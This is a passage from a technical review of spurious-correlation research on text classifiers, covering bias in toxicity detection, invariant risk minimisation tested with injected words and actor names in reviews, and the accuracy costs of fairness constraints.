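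Measured mean accuracy over the 16 groups also differed little between methods: 77.6 percent with the pipeline's patterns, between 78.0 and 78.2 percent with the simpler ones, and 77.7 percent with standard training. Product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by seven points but did not raise its average-group accuracy. It made the groups more equal mostly by reducing errors in some groups while increasing them in others.

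Reducing false alarms does not raise worst-group accuracy as long as the group with the lowest accuracy consists of toxic comments. A site mainly concerned with wrongly removing harmless comments about Black or LGBTQ people might therefore prefer the classifier with the lower score.

### A control with sentiment words

The film-review experiment in *UNMASK* served as a control for the pipeline. BERT did not measurably use any of the 13 word features, which were sets of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent". Rewriting the reviews to remove these words while keeping the sentiment changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.7 points on IMDB reviews and 0.3 points on single sentences from another dataset.

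Refitting the last layer to debias the IMDB classifier against the eight sets tested there barely changed its accuracy (92.07 to 91.85 percent), and most other methods also changed it little. Balancing therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy. The IMDB reviews have equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so balancing the groups did not shift the threshold as it does for toxic comments.

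The refitted classifier did not generalise better either. Its accuracy rose from 87.8 to 89.0 percent on the single sentences but fell from 91.4 to 90.7 percent on Yelp reviews and from 79.0 to 75.3 percent on tweets.

LEACE was the exception. Using it to erase the eight sets from BERT's vectors lowered accuracy on IMDB from 92.1 to 72.2 percent. As with INLP, the erasure probably also removed information that the task needs, in this case about praise in general. Replacing "excellent" with another compliment leaves the praise intact, so the classifier may depend on what these words have in common without depending on any particular one.

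The control is evidence that the pipeline does not flag every predictive word. But it covers only one training run of one model, and the selected words were genuine signs of sentiment. It does not show whether the check would clear a spurious word, such as a director's name, that the classifier did not use.

### Larger and better-trained models

RoBERTa was pre-trained more extensively than BERT. This helped on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, where RoBERTa reached 74.5 percent accuracy after standard training, compared with 52.4 percent for BERT. But stronger pre-training evidently did not solve the problem on CivilComments, where RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 3.3 points lower than BERT's.

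The editing tests in *UNMASK* give little support for its suggestion that RoBERTa may have learned the link between identity and toxicity more deeply than BERT. Removing religious terms lowered RoBERTa's toxicity probability by 42.6 points and BERT's by 43.0, and for most other patterns the effect on RoBERTa was also slightly smaller. RoBERTa may instead have been more reluctant to call comments toxic. The two models were almost equal after the last layer was refitted.

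Zhang reports that moving from a small version of BERT to the standard one improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by up to 12 percent, but only when training balanced the toxic and non-toxic comments. Without such balancing, larger models could lose more than 10 percent in worst-group accuracy across the datasets in the thesis. These results partly contradict the 2020 findings of Sagawa and colleagues that larger models did worse on exceptions. Zhang notes that earlier studies often used older model designs or trained their models from scratch.

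Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the classes are balanced. Repeating toxic comments or giving them more weight made it collapse as training went on. Zhang attributes this to overfitting on the small group of toxic comments that receives most of the extra repetition or weight. Discarding non-toxic comments avoided the collapse but wasted data. Combining the two methods, by discarding some non-toxic comments and repeating toxic ones less often, worked better on CivilComments than any of the standard approaches. Hill and colleagues note that refitting only the last layer also avoids the instability, because the vectors can no longer change.

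Training on equal numbers of comments from each group may still not give equal accuracy. Zhang found that the vectors of minority groups vary more than those of majority groups with the same label. For one minority group of toxic comments in CivilComments, the variance along the main direction was over 1.5 times that of its majority counterpart. Comments that are more spread out are harder for a single linear layer to classify, no matter how many it is trained on.

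### Other recent results, from word counts to language models

Two other studies from 2026 tested robust training methods on the benchmark with very different classifiers.

| Classifier and method | Overall | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|
| Every comment called non-toxic | 88.6% | 0% |
| Linear classifier, standard training | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Linear classifier, Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Linear classifier, LV-Group | 82.8% | 51.6% |
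| Eight language models, standard weights | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| Eight language models, Group DRO weights | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| Eight language models, robust satisficing | 72.1% | 59.7% |
| BERT, standard training | 92.6% | 59.0% |
| BERT, last layer refitted | 91.0% | 71.8% |

Chen and colleagues used a linear classifier on counts of short character or word sequences to compare training objectives without the influence of a pre-trained model. With standard training, the classifier detected almost no toxic comments in its worst group and barely beat the trivial rule. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 43 points and lowered overall accuracy by 12 points.

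Their own method, LV-Group, is their ε-weighted objective with the highest group loss in place of the average loss. It minimises

(1 − ε) · (highest group loss) + ε · (highest loss on any single comment)

after setting aside unusual comments. The first term protects against a change in the groups' shares, and the second against problems that the groups do not capture. The method beat Group DRO on both measures. Setting aside the unusual comments without adding the second term did not help, so the improvement came from the term itself. The size of a trade-off between groups is therefore partly a property of the training method. It also depends on the classifier, since BERT with standard training already did better on both measures than LV-Group did with word counts.

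Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined eight open language models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. They did not train the models on the comments. They only learned how much weight to give each model's predicted probabilities. Their method starts from an acceptable level of loss, τ, and looks for weights w with the smallest κ that satisfies

R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ · D(q, q₀) for every q

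Here q is a possible mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, q₀ is the mix in the reference data, R is the expected loss, and D measures how far apart the two mixes are. A small κ means the loss grows slowly as the mix changes. The method does not use identity labels, yet it improved worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points and overall accuracy by 2.0 points over standard weights.

All three combinations had a lower overall accuracy than a rule that labels every comment non-toxic. The best one was 72.1 percent accurate, so it misclassified 27.9 percent of comments. Only 11.4 percent of test comments are toxic, so most of its errors must have been harmless comments flagged as toxic. Even if it had missed every toxic comment, it would have wrongly flagged almost 19 percent of the harmless ones. The models apparently applied a broader definition of toxicity than the annotators did. BERT learned the annotators'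 standard from 269,000 examples, including any bias in it, so its higher accuracy does not prove that its judgements are better.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest current language models, which are far more capable than the eight in the study. But they suggest that a general-purpose model needs some adjustment to a site's own standard before anyone can compare its errors across groups. When a model raises so many false alarms overall, a difference in its errors between two identities may come more from a threshold that is too low for all comments than from reliance on particular identity terms.

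## Injected words and actor names in reviews: training for invariance across data sources

Most of the methods tested on CivilComments require the user to specify the suspect feature or each comment's group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires neither, but it does need training data from several sources in which the spurious correlation differs in strength. It penalises a classifier for using any feature whose relation to the label changes between sources.

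### How the penalty works

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), explain the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 percent of those photographed in another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Pooling the photographs would hide this difference, so IRM treats the two sets as separate environments. It then looks for a representation of the input for which the same last layer works best in every environment.

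Checking this directly would mean finding the best last layer for each environment again and again during training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a more practical loss:

Σ over environments e of [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · f) at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the classifier's score before it is converted into a probability, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies every score. The slope is zero in any environment where rescaling the scores would not improve the fit. The penalty weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance. At λ = 0, the loss is the same as in standard training, with each environment weighted equally.

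To see what λ does, suppose a classifier sees only one word, which points to the right label in 70 percent of texts from one environment and 90 percent from another. The classifier assigns a score c, which corresponds to a probability q, to the label that the word suggests. The slope in each environment is then c · (q − p), where p is the word's accuracy there. The slope is zero in the first environment when q is 0.7 and in the second when q is 0.9. Both slopes are zero only when c = 0, which means the classifier ignores the word.

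Standard training would set q to 80 percent. With λ = 10, the loss is lowest at about 75 percent, so the classifier still relies on the word. With λ = 100, it is lowest just above 50 percent, and the word has almost no influence. If the word were equally accurate in both sources, the penalty would not reduce its influence.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 and 90 percent of the pictures in the two training environments but in only 10 percent of the test pictures. They also deliberately mislabelled some pictures, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75 percent of the time.

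| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Training accuracy is expected to be lower when a model ignores the colour. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, makes the more general point that a model of the process that generated the data can have a higher training error than one that uses spurious correlations. But deleting the colour worked better than IRM in both columns, so IRM is most useful when developers cannot name the spurious feature or remove it cleanly.

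### Injected words in book reviews

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested IRM on text. They kept DistilBERT's parameters fixed and trained only a linear layer on its output, so standard training and IRM adjusted the same weights. In one task, the classifier predicted whether readers had found an Amazon book review helpful. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of", so that the inserted word matched the review's label in 70 percent of cases in one environment and 90 percent in the other. In the final test, the inserted word always pointed to the wrong label.

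With λ = 100, IRM lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 75.8 percent on validation data where the correlation held, and raised it from 11.7 to 67.2 percent on a test set where it was reversed. The reversed test set contains only minority-group reviews, so the second change is the gain for that group. If minority-group reviews made up 20 percent of the validation data, as in training, and were equally hard in both sets, IRM would leave overall accuracy unchanged when they made up about 27 percent of all reviews. The difference between 75.8 and 67.2 percent suggests that the IRM classifier still used the inserted words to some extent.

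Grunenwald and colleagues repeated the test with two other sources of correlation and two other tasks, sorting news articles into four topics and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. In the "hidden cause" setting, an unobserved variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the "selection" setting, they inserted nothing and chose texts in which an existing property correlated with the label. For example, most of the helpful book reviews they kept had high star ratings. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correlation held and when it was reversed.

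| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the word | −5.6 / +55.5 | −4.1 / +38.1 | −2.2 / +58.1 |
| Hidden cause | −3.6 / +13.7 | −11.7 / +45.5 | −2.2 / +6.9 |
| Selection | −5.5 / +17.7 | −4.5 / +8.0 | −7.8 / +49.2 |

The losses range from 2.2 to 11.7 points and the gains from 6.9 to 58.1, but the gains apply only if the correlation reverses completely. For book reviews in the selection setting, the same calculation as before gives a break-even share of about 39 percent.

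The size of the gain also depended on errors that Grunenwald and colleagues had added to the training labels. In the settings where the label determined the word, they changed 20 percent of the labels before inserting the words, which made the text a less reliable predictor of the label. In separate runs on book reviews, the standard classifier's accuracy on reversed data was 41.2 percent without label errors and 6.1 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong, while IRM's stayed at about 67 percent throughout. On news articles without label errors, standard training was more accurate than IRM on the reversed data, at 80.7 percent against 73.3 percent.

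Those runs also conflict with part of the table. In all 12 comparisons with a hidden cause, standard training beat IRM on reversed data, by 2.3 to 5.4 points. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Grunenwald and colleagues used the runs to choose λ, picking 100 because it usually gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on reversed data. A developer who does not know how a correlation will change has no such data for choosing λ.

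IRM also needs environments in which the spurious correlation differs in strength. Its accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the difference between the two environments grew. Grunenwald and colleagues built this difference into their data, but naturally occurring sources may not have it. They cite two earlier studies in which IRM had little or no consistent advantage over standard training on natural environments, such as genres of text. In one, IRM did better once the researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias.

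Another experiment used an existing correlation between gender and profession. The classifier had to tell apart two professions, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. In the two training environments, 99 and 80 percent of the people had the gender more common in their profession, and in the test data nobody did. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised test accuracy from 43.4 to 78.8 percent. The average gain was 43.9 points for professions with similar biographies and 26.9 points for professions with very different ones, where the standard classifier could use better clues than gender. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4 to only 47.1 percent, which is still below chance. Grunenwald and colleagues do not report accuracy on data with the usual correlation for these pairs, so whether IRM reduced it is unknown.

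### Actor names in film reviews

"Moon" and "sun" have no obvious connection with a book's merits, but a language model may already associate an actor's name with certain kinds of film, which makes the name's influence harder to remove. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) developed a test using actors' names in IMDB reviews. A program finds the names and replaces some of them with one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. Each test review then appears in three versions: with its original name, with the name assigned to its sentiment, and with the name assigned to the opposite sentiment.

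Very few replacements are enough to mislead a classifier. When Eshuijs and colleagues made them in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, the language model GPT-2 classified 84.1 percent of positive reviews correctly with the original name but only 54.3 percent with the misleading one. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9 to 33.4 percent.

Grunenwald and colleagues used the same test with frozen DistilBERT. They replaced names in 5 percent of the training reviews so that Morgan Freeman signaled a positive review and Adam Sandler a negative one. The names matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85 percent of the time in the other. The table compares standard training with IRM at λ = 100.

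| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% | −14.4 |
| Name disagrees | 57.4% | 67.1% | +9.7 |
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 71.6% | −4.3 |

IRM would improve accuracy on reviews with one of the two names only if the name were misleading in more than 14.4/(14.4 + 9.7), or about 60 percent, of them. In the training data, the name was misleading in 7.5 percent of these reviews. At that share, IRM would lower accuracy on them by 12.6 points.

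The loss on unaltered reviews matters even more for overall accuracy, because most reviews mention neither actor. Even if every inserted name were misleading, IRM would raise overall accuracy only if reviews with inserted names made up more than 31 percent of the total.

This loss more likely comes from the penalty applying to the whole classifier than from the removal of useful information about the two actors. The training environments differed in how the names were used in fewer than 1 percent of reviews (15 percent of 5 percent), so only a heavy penalty could do much to change how the classifier used the names. Such a penalty probably also weakened the classifier's use of genuine signs of sentiment, especially if DistilBERT's fixed output mixes these with information about actors.

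A lighter penalty avoided the drop in average accuracy but left most of the classifier's reliance on names. Average accuracy in the table below weights the three versions of the test reviews equally. The last three columns show how many points of accuracy the classifier lost when a misleading name replaced the original.

| | Average accuracy | Loss, negative reviews | Loss, positive reviews | Sensitivity score |
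|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

With λ = 10, the classifier's average accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Grunenwald and colleagues do not report its accuracy on each version of the reviews, so the break-even share cannot be calculated. The average also gives equal weight to misleading and helpful names, which favours a classifier that ignores names.

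The sensitivity score, which Eshuijs and colleagues introduced as the anti-correlated accuracy change, is the mean of the two losses:

score = ½ · Σ over both labels of (accuracy with original name − accuracy with misleading name)

A loss for one label and a gain for the other can cancel out in this mean. With λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive reviews by 5.1, so the mean was only 4.9 points. Both names apparently pushed the classifier towards "positive", even Adam Sandler's, which had accompanied negative reviews in training. If the direction of each change is ignored, the mean is 10.0 points at λ = 100 and 6.3 at λ = 75. The classifier was therefore less sensitive to the names at λ = 75, and also more accurate.

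The best λ depended on how often the names appeared. When Grunenwald and colleagues inserted them in 25 percent of training reviews, λ = 50 raised average accuracy from 71.7 to 72.8 percent and lowered the score from 29.1 to 11.5, without any change of direction.

### Which invariance to ask for

IRM requires data from more than one source, whereas the independence conditions of Veitch and colleagues need only one dataset. A classifier that is invariant to a feature can use only the parts of the text that the feature does not influence. Those parts may still be correlated with the feature, depending on how the data were generated.

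| How the data arose | Example | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | A reviewer picks a star rating and writes a review to explain it | Independent of the feature among texts with the same label |
| The text shapes the label, and a hidden cause links feature and label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and book buyers both write more cheerfully and vote more generously | Independent of the feature across all texts |
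| The text shapes the label, and selection links feature and label | The dataset contains mostly cheerful helpful reviews and gloomy unhelpful ones | Independent of the feature among texts with the same label |

In the first case, a reviewer's words reflect the rating. If the rating is correlated with the film's genre, the words will be too, even those that have nothing to do with genre. The correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating. In the second case, the parts of the text that the feature does not influence are unrelated to it, so independence has to hold across all texts. The third case also requires assuming that the feature itself gives readers no reason to choose one label over the other.

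Veitch and colleagues tested the first two conditions by training BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one or the other. In an artificial test, they added a meaningless ending to words such as "the" ("thexxxxx") so that the ending correlated with the star rating. The label shapes the text in this test. With the penalty that applies within each label, switching the endings changed the predicted label in 1.4 percent of reviews. With the other penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8 percent, and strengthening it enough to make predictions stable greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

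In two tests with real features, the classifier predicted either a review's helpfulness or whether the product belonged to the category "Clothing", and the review's sentiment was the spurious feature. As the correlation between sentiment and the label moved away from its strength in training, the standard classifier's accuracy fell steeply, and for helpfulness it eventually dropped below chance. The penalty that matched the origin of the data gave the most stable accuracy, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

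These conditions can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues assume that the parts of the text that the feature does not influence are uncorrelated with it once the right condition holds. That may be false for toxic comments. On a forum hostile to gay people, comments may mention them more often and contain more insults. The mentions do not cause the insults, but forcing predictions to be independent of the mentions would also make the classifier give less weight to insults. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too cautious in such cases.

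The origin of the data also matters for IRM, because the shares of the labels can differ between sources. Suppose "murder" is four times as common in descriptions of thrillers as in descriptions of romances. In a catalogue with equal numbers of both, 80 percent of the descriptions containing the word are of thrillers. If only 10 percent of the catalogue are thrillers, this falls to 31 percent. The best last layer therefore differs between the two catalogues, and IRM would penalise the use of a good clue. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the shares of the labels equal in every environment.

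### The cost of equal flagging rates

Independence across all texts means that a classifier must flag the same share of texts with and without a term. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this forces errors whenever the true shares differ:

error rate with the term + error rate without it ≥ difference between the true shares

Suppose 30 percent of comments with a term are toxic, compared with 10 percent of comments without it. If a classifier flags r percent of each group, it must misclassify at least |30 − r| percent of the comments with the term and at least |10 − r| percent of the others. These two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points for any r, so at least one of them must be 10 percent or higher, even if the classifier could otherwise recognise every toxic comment.

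The effect on overall accuracy can still be small. Suppose 3 percent of comments contain the term, and the classifier flags 10 percent of comments with the term and 10 percent of those without it. It could classify every comment without the term correctly and still be wrong about 20 percent of those with it. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points, but the classifier would miss two thirds of the toxic comments that contain the term. The bound weights the two kinds of text equally, so it does not depend on how common the term is.

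Under partial independence, where the classifier may flag the two kinds of text at rates that differ by d points, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls from 20 to 20 − d points. For identity mentions in the CivilComments training data, where the toxic shares are 16.4 and 7.9 percent, equal flagging rates would force the two error rates to add up to at least 8.5 points.

Actual losses can be larger than the bound requires. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on census data to predict whether a person had a high income, as 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women did. Their strongest debiasing penalty reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points. It also raised the sum of the error rates for men and women from 27.5 to 36.0 points, although the bound for a 2.8-point gap is only 16.9.

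Independence within each label does not require this loss of accuracy, because a perfect classifier satisfies it even when the true shares differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier is also possible when only equal error rates are required. An imperfect classifier may still lose accuracy under either requirement. For instance, if it catches a larger share of toxic comments with the term than without it, the easiest way to equalise the two rates may be to catch fewer of those with the term.

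### An early test on toxic comments

Adragna, Creager and colleagues applied IRM to toxicity classification in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020). They selected news-site comments so that mentions of an identity agreed with the label "toxic" in 80 percent of one training environment, 90 percent of the other and 10 percent of the test data. Half the comments in each set were toxic. The classifier was a logistic regression on sentence vectors from a fixed language model.

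| Identity | Correlation holds: standard | Correlation holds: IRM | Reversed: standard | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

If accuracy within each group was the same in both tests, the break-even share is about 39 percent for comments about Black people and about 56 percent for comments about LGBTQ people. For comments about neurodiverse people, IRM did slightly worse on both kinds of data. Adragna and colleagues also used accuracy on the reversed data to help choose the settings of both methods, so the results may overstate how well IRM performs.

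Adragna and colleagues then looked for the feature that IRM had kept. They represented each comment by either the sum or the mean of its word vectors. The two differ only in scale, and the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. With the sum, IRM classified 62.3 percent of the reversed data correctly. With the mean, its accuracy was 50 percent on both kinds of data, no better than guessing. The main invariant feature was therefore probably comment length, which predicted toxicity about equally well in every environment even though length does not make a comment toxic. They expect such a classifier to do worse on Twitter, which limits the length of posts.
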